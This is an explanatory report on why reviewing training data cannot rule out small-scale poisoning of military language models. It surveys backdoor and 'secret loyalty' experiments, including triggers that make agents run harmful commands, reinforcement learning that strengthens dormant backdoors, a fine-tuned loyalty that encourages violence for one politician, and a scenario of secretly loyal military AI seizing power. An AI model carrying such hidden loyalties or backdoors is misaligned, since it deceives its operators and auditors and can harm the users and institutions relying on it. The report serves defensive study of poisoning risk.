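# Why reviewing training data cannot rule out small-scale poisoning of military AI models

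## How a military model is trained and what a data review would have to show

Data poisoning is the deliberate placing or altering of training items so that an AI model learns a behaviour its developer did not intend. An item placed or altered for this purpose is a poisoned document. This report concerns large language models, which produce text by predicting one token at a time. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. These models learn their behaviour from examples rather than written rules, so a person who can slip examples into the training data gains some influence over what the model does.

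Armed forces mostly get AI models from commercial developers. In May 2026 the Pentagon cleared eight firms to deploy AI on its classified networks (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). A military that adopts a commercial model is exposed to any poisoning that happened during its training. The obvious precaution is a data review, in which people or software inspect the training items for poison, before or after training. How much assurance a review gives depends on what went into the model and who was involved in making it.

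### From web text to military assistant

Developers of the leading proprietary models do not release their training data, which the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), describing an openly documented model, criticizes. The example here therefore has to be an open model. This section uses NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) because the company published much of the data and the recipe, and because its agreement with the Pentagon centres on its Nemotron models, as TechSpot reported.

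Training starts with pretraining, in which the model processes text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to get better at predicting the next token. NVIDIA used 20 trillion tokens, or about 15 trillion English words. It chose the first 15 trillion tokens for breadth and the last 5 trillion for quality. Web pages collected by automated crawlers, together with model-written text based on such pages, made up about 49% of the first part and 38% of the second, or roughly 9 trillion tokens. The rest included computer code from the public hosting site GitHub, Wikipedia, academic and legal texts, Reddit discussions and material in eleven languages other than English. The Instella developers also used trillions of tokens, pretraining their model on 7.1 trillion.

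At this stage, the training data comes from millions of people who have no dealings with the developer, and anyone who can publish a web page or upload code can try to add to it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, that such an attacker needs no access to the company. But the attacker's text may not pass the developer's filters, enter the final selection, or have the intended effect. In the report's opening scenario, foreign operatives improve their odds by stealing engineers' credentials, working out what the company's filters let through, and flooding public code repositories with material that will pass. Some pretraining text is also written by other models, so a compromised model could introduce poisoned data as early as pretraining. NVIDIA, for example, used a model from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba,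 to write 5.4 million summaries of court cases.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful one, and usually starts with fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. The batch sizes and sequence lengths in NVIDIA's account imply at most about 70 billion tokens of fine-tuning, less than 0.5% of the pretraining volume. Each example has more influence than in pretraining, and the data comes from different suppliers. Data vendors helped prepare search problems that take 50 to 100 queries to solve, and public datasets supplied real software bugs to fix. Other developers' models wrote many of the worked solutions. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the demonstrations for roughly 370,000 conversations about operating a computer terminal, and other Chinese models (Qwen, MiniMax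 and GLM) served as teachers for other skills.

Banerjee and Aarne argue that an attacker generally needs inside access to poison post-training data, because most of it comes from private sources. They also think companies probably vet this data less strictly than web text, but they give no measurements. NVIDIA's list suggests that inside access extends beyond its own employees to the vendor's staff, the maintainers of a public dataset and whoever trained the teacher model.

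NVIDIA did check its fine-tuning data. For safety examples in six languages, software translated each one back into English, compared it with the original and discarded the worst matches, about 10 to 15% per language. Staff then reviewed a few of the best and worst by hand. For demonstrations of software repair, a program removed runs in which the model used forbidden commands or got stuck in loops. These checks are designed to catch poor-quality examples, so a poisoned example in fluent German, or a tidy and successful repair with something extra in it, could pass them all.

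Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), on NVIDIA's newer models, describes the usual arrangement, in which each task has either a verifier (a program that checks the answer) or a reward model (a second model that scores responses where no mechanical check exists). The model makes 16 attempts at each task, and a single attempt can run to 128,000 tokens. The developer supplies the tasks and graders, but the model writes most of the text during training, so much of the material does not yet exist if an inspector reviews the data beforehand. An attacker could tamper with this stage by altering either a task or its grader.

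Banerjee and Aarne note that if a company trains a model on its users' ratings, attackers could poison it by prompting it to give slanted answers and rewarding them with a thumbs-up. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT Mil, the version of OpenAI's chatbot for the American armed forces, does not use their data for training. That policy prevents this attack through conversations inside the military system, but it doesn't cover feedback that the developer collected from the public for the underlying model.

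Some models then go through a further round of fine-tuning for military work. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes a small one, meant to run on a laptop without a network connection. The team fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million question-and-answer records drawn from military documents and websites. One language model summarised each document, another wrote questions and answers from it, and a third graded every pair as fit to keep, correct or discard. Three experienced army officers vetted test questions for the project, fewer than 6,000 in all, but a language model did the quality control on the training records.

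Larger efforts have followed. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan to train military versions of commercial models in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that by September 2026 officials were discussing early deployments of "military-tuned frontier AI models". Because this last layer of training data is secret, ordinary web authors can't easily plant text in it. A cleared insider still could, and the data presumably includes some hostile text already, since intelligence archives hold a good deal that adversaries wrote. Secrecy also does not change the earlier layers of training data.

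### Backdoors, triggers and hidden loyalties

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present. The trigger can be a phrase, a meaningless string of characters that nobody would type by accident, or a circumstance that the model recognises. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of an autonomous drone that works normally until it detects a particular visual marker on the battlefield, and then malfunctions or fails to engage.

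Kwon and colleagues define a hidden loyalty, which they call a "secret loyalty", in two 2026 texts, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* and its companion summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. A model has one when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without the knowledge of its operators, auditors and users. The principal may be a state, a company, an executive or anyone else with the means to compromise a model. A slant that the model picked up by chance from its training data is a fault but not a secret loyalty, because no one intended it. Nor does the definition cover a published rule that the model should favour its owner, which is an open loyalty that customers and regulators can contest.

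Suppose a headquarters uses a planning assistant to compare courses of action, and someone has trained it to favour one commander, General A. It normally compares plans on their merits. But when communications with the capital are down and the staff ask who should control the reserves, it slightly overstates the risks of the alternatives to General A's plan. It ranks that plan first in 65 cases out of 100, where an untampered assistant would do so in 50. A staff officer who reads any one of these answers will find it reasonable.

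In this invented case, General A is the principal and the loss of communications is the trigger. Because the behaviour occurs only when triggered, the loyalty is also a backdoor. Not every backdoor is a loyalty, since a code word that makes a model print gibberish serves no principal. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) defines triggered loyalty statistically, as a measurable rise in the probability of outputs that favour the principal, relative to the unaltered model, which occurs only under a private activation condition. By that definition, the evidence is the gap between 50 and 65. To detect it, an investigator needs many answers under the right condition and something to compare them with.

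A secret loyalty can also work without a fixed trigger. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies loyalties on two scales. The first is what activates the loyalty, from a single password at the narrow end to a model that weighs every conversation for a chance to help its principal. The second is what the model then does, from one prescribed output to whatever it judges most useful. At the broad end of both scales, the assistant would need no signal about communications. It would understand what General A wants and look for chances to advance it, so a reviewer would have no code word to search for and no standard response to recognise. Kwon and colleagues treat whether anyone can build this today as an open research question. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the situational awareness and agency to scheme for someone in this way, though they think later models may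 acquire them. They also doubt that poisoned web text alone could instil anything so precise.

Militaries have a particular reason to worry about planted behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Acceptance tests cover situations that the testers thought of, mostly in peacetime, and may never trigger a behaviour tied to a mutiny or a disputed order. The military could first observe the behaviour during a real crisis, when it is already doing damage.

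*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes an extreme case in which autonomous military systems are secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. The systems pass their security tests, enter service widely and later seize power on that person's order. Davidson and colleagues expect militaries to vet what they buy, but doubt that this would be enough, partly because the supplier might be the only organisation with the skill to examine its own product, and partly because the loyalty may be introduced long before procurement. If the AI systems inside a company are already secretly loyal to someone, they can pass that loyalty on to the systems they help to build and try to get those systems through the tests. Davidson and colleagues think executives of AI companies are the people most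 likely to control such systems, ahead of officials and foreign adversaries.

The scenario assumes AI far more capable than what existed when they published it in April 2025, as they acknowledge. At that time, they wrote, deception that developers had trained into a model was crude and easy to discover, and secretly building a loyalty into a prominent system would have been very hard. But a year later, Kwon and colleagues wrote that researchers can already train proof-of-concept versions of narrow loyalties into openly available models. The coup is still a projection, but producing advice that leans towards General A would require much less advanced technology. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its author calls a rough research note, names data poisoning as one way a malicious actor could instil such loyalties. A data review is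 supposed to prevent that poisoning.

### Finding poison and ruling it out

If a review turns up a suspicious document, and analysts confirm that it is hostile and not merely strange, as a great deal of web text is, they have established that someone tampered with the data. They will not know from the document alone whether the model learned from it or how many others there are.

A review that turns up nothing is harder to interpret. Its value depends on one quantity, the probability *c* that the review would have raised the alarm if poison had been there. Let *p* be the probability of poison as it stood before the review, and assume for simplicity that clean data never cause a false alarm. After a clean result, Bayes' rule gives the remaining probability as

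*p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*).

If a buyer starts with a 10% suspicion that the training data is poisoned, a clean result from a review that would catch the poison 99% of the time lowers that suspicion to about 0.1%. If the review would catch it 50% of the time, the suspicion falls only to 5.3%, and at 5% it falls only to 9.5%. Extra work on a review makes a clean result more reassuring only if it raises the chance of catching poison, so even a large and careful review may tell the buyer almost nothing.

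The value of *c* is not known in advance, but a developer can estimate it by planting known test items in a dataset and counting how many the reviewers catch. This is worth doing, but the result holds only for poison that resembles the test items. An attacker can use some other kind, and an insider who has studied the filters will do so. To rule poison out, a review would need a high *c* for every form of poison that could work on the model, including forms nobody has yet described.

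The review would also have to cover everything that shaped the weights. For a model like Nemotron 3 Ultra, that means the web text, the vendors' files, the reinforcement learning tasks and graders, and the teacher models, whose own training data NVIDIA's reviewers probably never had. Even then, inspecting each stage separately may not be enough. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that an attacker could split the poison between pretraining and post-training so that each part looks innocuous without the other. Banerjee and Aarne also describe an attack that no review of the original training data would reveal, in which an adversary trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the legitimate weights with its weights.

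If an attack needs only a small, fixed number of poisoned documents, a filter can remove nearly all of them and still leave enough for the attack to work. Experimenters have planted simple backdoors with as few as 250 documents. In most quality control, removing 95% of the defective items is a good result because the damage shrinks with the number of defects left. The same is true of poisoned documents only if an attacker needs them to make up a substantial share of the training data.

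## Pretraining experiments: how many poisoned documents are enough

Researchers measure poison in a dataset by the number of poisoned documents (the poison count) or by the fraction of the training data they make up (the poison share). At the scale of modern pretraining, the two measures lead to very different estimates of the danger. If an attack required poisoning 0.1% of Nemotron 3 Ultra's 20 trillion pretraining tokens, the attacker would have to get 20 billion tokens into the corpus, or about 12 million documents of 1,680 tokens each. If it required a fixed count, say 250 documents, the attacker would need only those 250 whether the corpus held 20 billion tokens or 20 trillion.

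It is natural to expect the share to matter, because clean text should dilute the poison. For some kinds of damage it does. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share of the pretraining text of small language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative loss of quality, Δ, roughly followed a power law,

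Δ ≈ *C* ε^*a*,

where ε is the poison share, and *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. All else being equal, an attacker who wants to do the same damage to a dataset ten times larger needs ten times as much poison.

A backdoor is a narrower goal because the model only has to learn one response to one trigger. The rest of its behavior can stay the same, so there is less reason to assume that clean text will interfere with that learning.

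### Image models and the first pretraining attacks

The first sign that backdoors might depend on the number of poisoned examples came from image models. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions and can then sort new pictures into categories. They wanted it to put any picture carrying a small visual mark into a category they chose. With 300 poisoned examples among 3 million captioned images (0.01%), they succeeded about half the time.

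They then kept the 300 poisoned examples and varied the size of the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million. The poisoned share fell sixtyfold, but the backdoor stayed almost as strong. With only 75 poisoned examples, it held up in datasets of up to a million images but weakened at two and three million, so adding clean data could weaken a backdoor when there were few enough poisoned examples. Training enough models to measure success rates directly would have cost too much, so Carlini and Terzis measured how much more similar a model rated two marked pictures than two unmarked ones, averaging eight models for each dataset size. Larger models were easier to poison. A model with 1 million parameters (weights) never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time.

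Armed forces use image models too, for example to pick out vehicles in drone footage. Such a model could in principle learn to label anything carrying a certain mark as a civilian lorry, and the 2021 results suggest that adding more clean images would not be enough to protect it. This is an inference from models with 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Training also made 30 passes over the dataset, and so used each poisoned image 30 times, while developers of large language models usually make far fewer passes over their text.

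Pretraining a language model is expensive, so for several years researchers mostly studied poisoning in the later stages of training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to poison pretraining itself and then check whether the effect survived in the finished chatbot. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens. They then post-trained every model on clean data, first by fine-tuning it on helpful and safe answers and then by preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one.

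The team tried to plant four behaviours, each in separate models. Three depended on a trigger: producing gibberish, repeating confidential text from the prompt, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, which needed no trigger, was a preference for one product over another or for a false answer to a factual comparison. Three of the four survived post-training, and the gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. The exception was compliance with harmful requests. Models poisoned for it gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones, although the trigger still visibly disrupted their output.

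The untriggered preference is the closest of these attacks to a hidden loyalty, because it favours one party in answers to ordinary questions. Zhang and colleagues tested it on new wordings of the comparisons they had poisoned, and counted a success when the model gave the favoured answer a higher probability than its rival. That is a much cruder slant than the one imagined earlier for General A, which would have to carry over to questions nobody had written down in advance. They planted the preference only at the full 0.1% share of the data, and tried smaller shares only for the gibberish attack, which survived post-training at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens.

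Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the poisoned share of the data and the number of poisoned tokens always changed in proportion. A share of 0.001%, for example, always meant a million tokens. The experiment therefore could not show whether an attacker would have to maintain the share or the number as datasets grow.

### The 72-model experiment

In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. The largest model therefore trained on more than 20 times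 as much clean text as the smallest. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

That made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each one, the team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions, and repeated every run with three random seeds (starting values for the random parts of training). This produced 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models.

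The planted behaviour was the gibberish backdoor from 2024. To measure it, the team had each model continue 300 ordinary text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable text is for a language model, so random characters score very high. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was visibly degraded.

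The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. For the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 0.00016%, or about one token in every 620,000. The table gives the poisoned share for each model size at the standard amount of training text, along with the final rise in perplexity shown in the charts in Anthropic's account of the study.

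| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The poisoned share fell by a factor of more than 20 from the first row to the last, but the backdoor did not weaken. If anything, it was weakest in the smallest model, where the share was highest. With 500 poisoned documents, the differences between model sizes nearly disappeared.

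The timing also supports this. Models trained with 500 poisoned documents learned the backdoor about a quarter of the way through training, while those trained with 250 learned it around the middle or later, after seeing a similar number of poisoned documents. According to Anthropic's charts, the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models learned it after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the 600-million-parameter model after somewhere between 150 and 250. The runs with 100 documents may therefore have ended just before the larger models would have learned the backdoor. The team tested no amounts between 100 and 250, so the attack's failure with 100 documents offers a buyer little reassurance.

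### Why the clean text made so little difference

Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects offset each other. A larger model trains on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example, so it needs fewer repetitions to pick up a rare pattern.

Larger models' greater ability to learn from few examples can only be part of the explanation. The 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models were each trained on half, standard and double amounts of text, and at each size the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents. The extra clean text must therefore have diluted the poison only weakly. One plausible reason, which the experiments did not test directly, is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so clean documents give the model hardly any occasion to unlearn its response to the trigger.

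To study this more closely without paying for dozens of full training runs, the team used Pythia, a published model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had saved copies at many stages of pretraining. The team resumed training from those copies with poison added. They also changed the planted behaviour to a switch from English to German after the trigger, which requires the model to keep writing sensibly. They could then measure the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts that produce the planted behaviour. The team varied the poison share from 0.1% to 5%, and models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates, whatever the share.

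The position of the poison mattered little either. The team inserted the same block of poisoned data about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway, and almost at the end. The model learned the backdoor equally fast at all three points, although by the last it had trained on four times as much clean text as at the first. It did need more poisoned examples in total when many of them shared a batch. A model adjusts its weights once per batch, and Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of adjustments matters as well as the number of examples. An attacker who scatters poisoned text across the web would rarely run into this problem.

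The Pythia results support the claim that the number of poisoned examples determines whether an attack succeeds, but they don't support 250 as a universal figure. In the test of position, the model reached a high success rate after about four batches of 1,024 poisoned examples, or about 4,100 in all. Part of the difference comes from crowding the poisoned examples into the same batches, and part may come from the behaviour being taught. The number needed stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, but it depends on what the attacker wants and on the details of training.

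When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text alone, the backdoor's success rate slowly fell from nearly 100%. In one series it fell roughly with the logarithm of the training time, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much clean training as the one before. The speed of the decline also varied with how the poison had been spread through the data, but they had only three such patterns to compare and chose not to propose a rule.

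In some models, the same clean training would also have made the trigger harder to find by trying many odd phrases. Just after poisoning, these models also reacted to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, so a tester could have stumbled on one of those. Within a short period of clean training, they mostly stopped reacting to similar phrases but still responded to the real trigger. The poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard tests, so its ordinary performance did not reveal the poisoning.

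### Survival through post-training

No military would field a model straight out of pretraining, so the practical danger depends on whether a backdoor survives the later stages of training. Souly and colleagues did not post-train their 72 models, but they did run a small test on the poisoned Pythia model. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples in which a user asks a question in German and gets an answer in English, and the success rate of the language-switching backdoor fell almost to zero.

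This result is encouraging, but the test conditions favoured the defender. The team knew what behaviour had been planted, so it could choose examples that taught the model the opposite. A developer who does not know what an attacker has planted has to rely on general safety training happening to cover it. That training might cover obedience to harmful requests, which it commonly targets and which did not survive in the 2024 experiments, but it is much less likely to cover a preference for a particular general.

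A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), a team based largely at Anthropic, studied poisoning from pretraining through post-training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, then turned them into command-line agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. All the poison was in the pretraining data. Post-training was clean and consisted of fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on computer tasks. The backdoor made the agent issue a specific harmful command on the user's machine, whereas earlier experiments had changed only what a chatbot wrote.

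The team compared a rare string, which somebody would have to place where the agent would read it, with ordinary text that could turn up in a user's own request at a particular organisation. With the ordinary trigger, the attacker would need no further access once the agent was in use. The team ran the agent 32 times on each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if the harmful command appeared at least once. At a poison share of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, the attack on the finished 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary trigger and 10.5% with the rare one, averaged over three training runs.

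Counting any success in 32 tries makes sense for an agent that meets its trigger repeatedly across many users, but it overstates the risk in any single use. On a single try, the average success rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. If the rare trigger had been equally likely to work on every prompt, a 1.8% chance per try would have produced at least one success in 32 tries on roughly 40% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated on a minority of prompts. A tester who knew the trigger but tried it on only a few prompts could easily have missed them.

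Inspectors who tested the model straight after pretraining and declared it clean would have been wrong. At that stage, the rare trigger worked on only 0.4% of prompts, but after fine-tuning on clean data it worked on 13.1%. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversational format used in the test, and could act on the planted association only once it had. Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed the rates very little.

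Ordinary tests of the finished agents did not reveal the poisoning either. Poisoned and clean models scored nearly the same on general ability, averaging 58.5% and 58.3% at the largest size. On prompts without the trigger, the finished poisoned agents issued the harmful command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Models trained on clean data never issued it.

Larger models were more vulnerable at the 0.1% share. With the ordinary trigger, the final rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. But results varied widely even among the three 1.7-billion models, which differed only in random seed and ended between 24.4% and 83.5%. How the poisoned documents were written mattered even more than model size. With a different style of document at the same share, the 4-billion agent reached only 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one.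 The number of poisoned documents is therefore a poor measure of the danger unless one also knows how effective they are.

The team also tried much smaller doses, with one training run for each. The table shows these results alongside the main ones for the largest model.

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Prompts with a success in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | ordinary | about 500,000 | 92.7% |
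| 4 billion | 100 billion | rare | about 500,000 | 10.5% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | rare | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | rare | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | rare | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | ordinary | 2,500 | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | rare | 50,000 | 0.6% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | rare | 2,500 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 to 4 billion (five runs) | 15 to 100 billion | either | 250 | 0.0% |

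The 1.4% rate at 2,500 documents shows that a faint trace of the backdoor can survive the whole training process at a share of 0.0005%. That is 14 prompts in a thousand, and roughly 22 harmful commands in 32,000 attempts. The same tasks produced no harmful commands without the trigger, so the effect is probably real. But it comes from a single run, and twenty times as many documents gave a lower rate, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise.

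These low-dose runs cannot show whether the count or the share governs this more demanding behaviour. With 50,000 documents, the middle-sized model reached 20.8%, while the smaller and larger ones stayed below 1%. A constant-count rule would not predict this pattern, and neither would a share-based rule, because the smallest model had the highest share and the lowest rate. Three nearly identical runs can end as far apart as 24% and 83%, so single runs are not enough to show which rule is right.

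Comparing document counts across experiments can also mislead, because documents differ in length. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them contained about 500,000 tokens, not much more than the 420,000 in the 72-model experiment's 250 documents. Those 250 documents reliably made pretrained models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish, while Hu and colleagues' 2,500 made one finished agent produce a harmful command on 1.4% of prompts.

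Other work from 2026 suggests that reinforcement learning is not a reliable way to remove backdoors. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that it did not consistently reduce the backdoors that remained after fine-tuning. It can even strengthen them. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) studied a dormant backdoor, planted during fine-tuning, that activated at most 0.2% of the time. After clean reinforcement learning, it activated 40% to 98% of the time on prompts of the kind used in training and 13% to 30% of the time on unfamiliar ones. This increase did not occur when the starting dose was weaker.

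### From experimental models to military ones

The claim that a few hundred poisoned documents are enough rests on experiments that tested a simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, before post-training. No larger poisoned pretraining run appears to have been published since. Applying the figure to a model that a military would buy therefore requires extrapolating to larger models, more complex behaviours and models that have been through post-training.

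One of these is scale. Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data is about 77 times the size of the largest dataset in the 72-model experiment, and 250 documents would make up about 0.000002% of it. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed roughly flat as the data grew twentyfold, so it is reasonable to worry that it would stay low at Nemotron's scale. Larger models were also more vulnerable in the 2026 agent experiments, which adds to the worry. But the trend may not hold beyond the range anyone has measured. With image models, 75 poisoned examples looked sufficient until the dataset passed a million images.

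Developers also often train on far more text per parameter than the experimenters did. Souly and colleagues used at most about 40 tokens per parameter, and only for their two smallest models. Zhang and colleagues used 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full dataset for the open OLMo models they copied. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on that full dataset would use nearly 300 tokens per parameter. In a longer run, more clean training follows each poisoned document, and clean training slowly weakens backdoors.

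Post-training adds further uncertainty. The agents in the 2026 experiments were fine-tuned on roughly 144,000 examples and then trained with reinforcement learning on 200 tasks. By comparison, NVIDIA used about 370,000 conversations for terminal skills alone. Heavier post-training might erase more of what a model learned from poisoned documents, but the evidence on reinforcement learning suggests it could also leave a backdoor intact or strengthen it.

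The largest gap is probably the complexity of the behaviour. To produce gibberish, a model only has to stop making sense when it sees a fixed string. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours require more poisoned documents, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant insecure code or defeat safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues that the 250-document result makes poisoning of the data pipeline more plausible, but does not prove that an attacker could install a complex policy for stealing data in a leading model. Hu and colleagues moved from gibberish to a harmful action, but it was still one fixed command, and it never appeared at 250 documents. A loyalty that shapes military advice would be even further from what these experiments have shown.

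These counts refer to documents that reached the training data, because the experimenters put them there directly. A real attacker might have to publish many more than 250 documents for 250 to get through. Anthropic argues that access to the training data was always a bigger obstacle for attackers than the exact number of documents. It also argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defence, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned text before the defender examines the data and the trained model. An insider or a compromised data supplier would have much easier access to the training data.

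Academic teams cannot afford pretraining runs at commercial scale, so the companies that build the largest models are best placed to test poisoning at that scale. Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers deliberately plant harmless backdoors at several doses in their large pretraining runs and check which still work after post-training. A supplier that did this could tell a defence ministry roughly how much poison of a given kind it takes for a backdoor to survive its training process, though the estimate would hold only for behaviours like the ones it had planted.

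## Fine-tuning experiments: planting a loyalty instead of a fixed response

The pretraining experiments mostly planted fixed responses. A loyalty has to work in situations the training data never covered, so teaching one may take far more poison. It is easiest to test this in fine-tuning, because each run takes little enough compute to repeat with many different amounts of poison.

### How many examples a fixed response needs

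After their pretraining work, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to obey harmful requests when a three-word trigger followed them. Each poisoned example paired a harmful question and the trigger with a compliant answer. For each of these, the team added an example that paired a harmful question without the trigger with a refusal, so that the model would learn to comply only when the trigger was present. The rest was harmless instruction data. The team varied the number of poisoned examples and the size of the whole dataset, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and ran each combination five times. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. When Zhang and colleagues planted the same behaviour in pretraining, it did not survive post-training.

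The team also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger. With 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training examples, the success rate passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned ones. That is 5 to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05 to 0.09% of the largest. Most of the results for the largest dataset come from a single run each, but they agree with the rest. The team fitted a curve to them:

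success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^*x*, with *x* = *b*^*k*,

where *n* is the number of training examples, *k* is the poison count and *b* is a constant a little below 1. Each extra poisoned example shrinks the exponent *x* and pushes the success rate towards 100%. Solving for *k* shows that a dataset 100 times larger (100,000 examples instead of 1,000) needs only about a sixth more poison for 80% success. Other formulas would fit the same points, as the team acknowledges, so the curve is a poor guide outside the range they tested. EdgeRunner 20B's fine-tuning set, with 1.6 million military records, lies well outside it. Ninety poisoned records would make up 0.006% of that set.

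The number of poisoned examples needed also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment. With 1,000 training examples, cutting the rate to a sixteenth raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The order of the examples mattered too. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 harmless examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. On GPT-3.5, about 100 German questions with English answers cut the rate of language switching to below 30%, although these examples taught the exact opposite of the planted behaviour. If a supplier fine-tunes in several stages, poison mixed into the last one probably has the best chance of reaching the customer.

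More complicated backdoors required more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small agent 161 times and also found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. But their backdoor, which leaked the user's credentials, never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and did so regularly only from about 1,000.

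Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, kept the response fixed and varied only the difficulty of the trigger. Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters had to produce one set sentence if and only if every phrase on a list appeared in the prompt. As the list grew from one phrase to ten, the models needed more training examples. After 10,000 triggered examples, they could apply a rule about one secret position in a list of 16 numbers with 86 to 94% accuracy, but they failed to learn a rule that combined all 16 positions. They memorised much of the training data for that rule but did no better than chance on new lists.

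A loyalty's activation condition, such as lost communications with the capital, is more complex than a code word. But unlike a secret arithmetic rule, it is an ordinary idea that appears many times in a language model's training text. Kaneko's results are therefore a reason to expect a higher count for a loyalty, but they don't show how much higher.

### A loyalty to one politician

In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger published the first experiment on planting a loyalty in a model, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-Instruct at three sizes (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) to serve one politician under narrow conditions. If a user voices extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help the politician, the model encourages the user, even to commit violence or sabotage. Otherwise it should behave like a normal assistant.

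The training file held 60,237 conversations, all written by other models. In some, both conditions held and the assistant encouraged the user. In the others, the user either was not extreme or was extreme but supported a different politician, and the assistant refused, to teach the model when to hold back. During training, a penalty discouraged the model from drifting from its original answers to ordinary chats.

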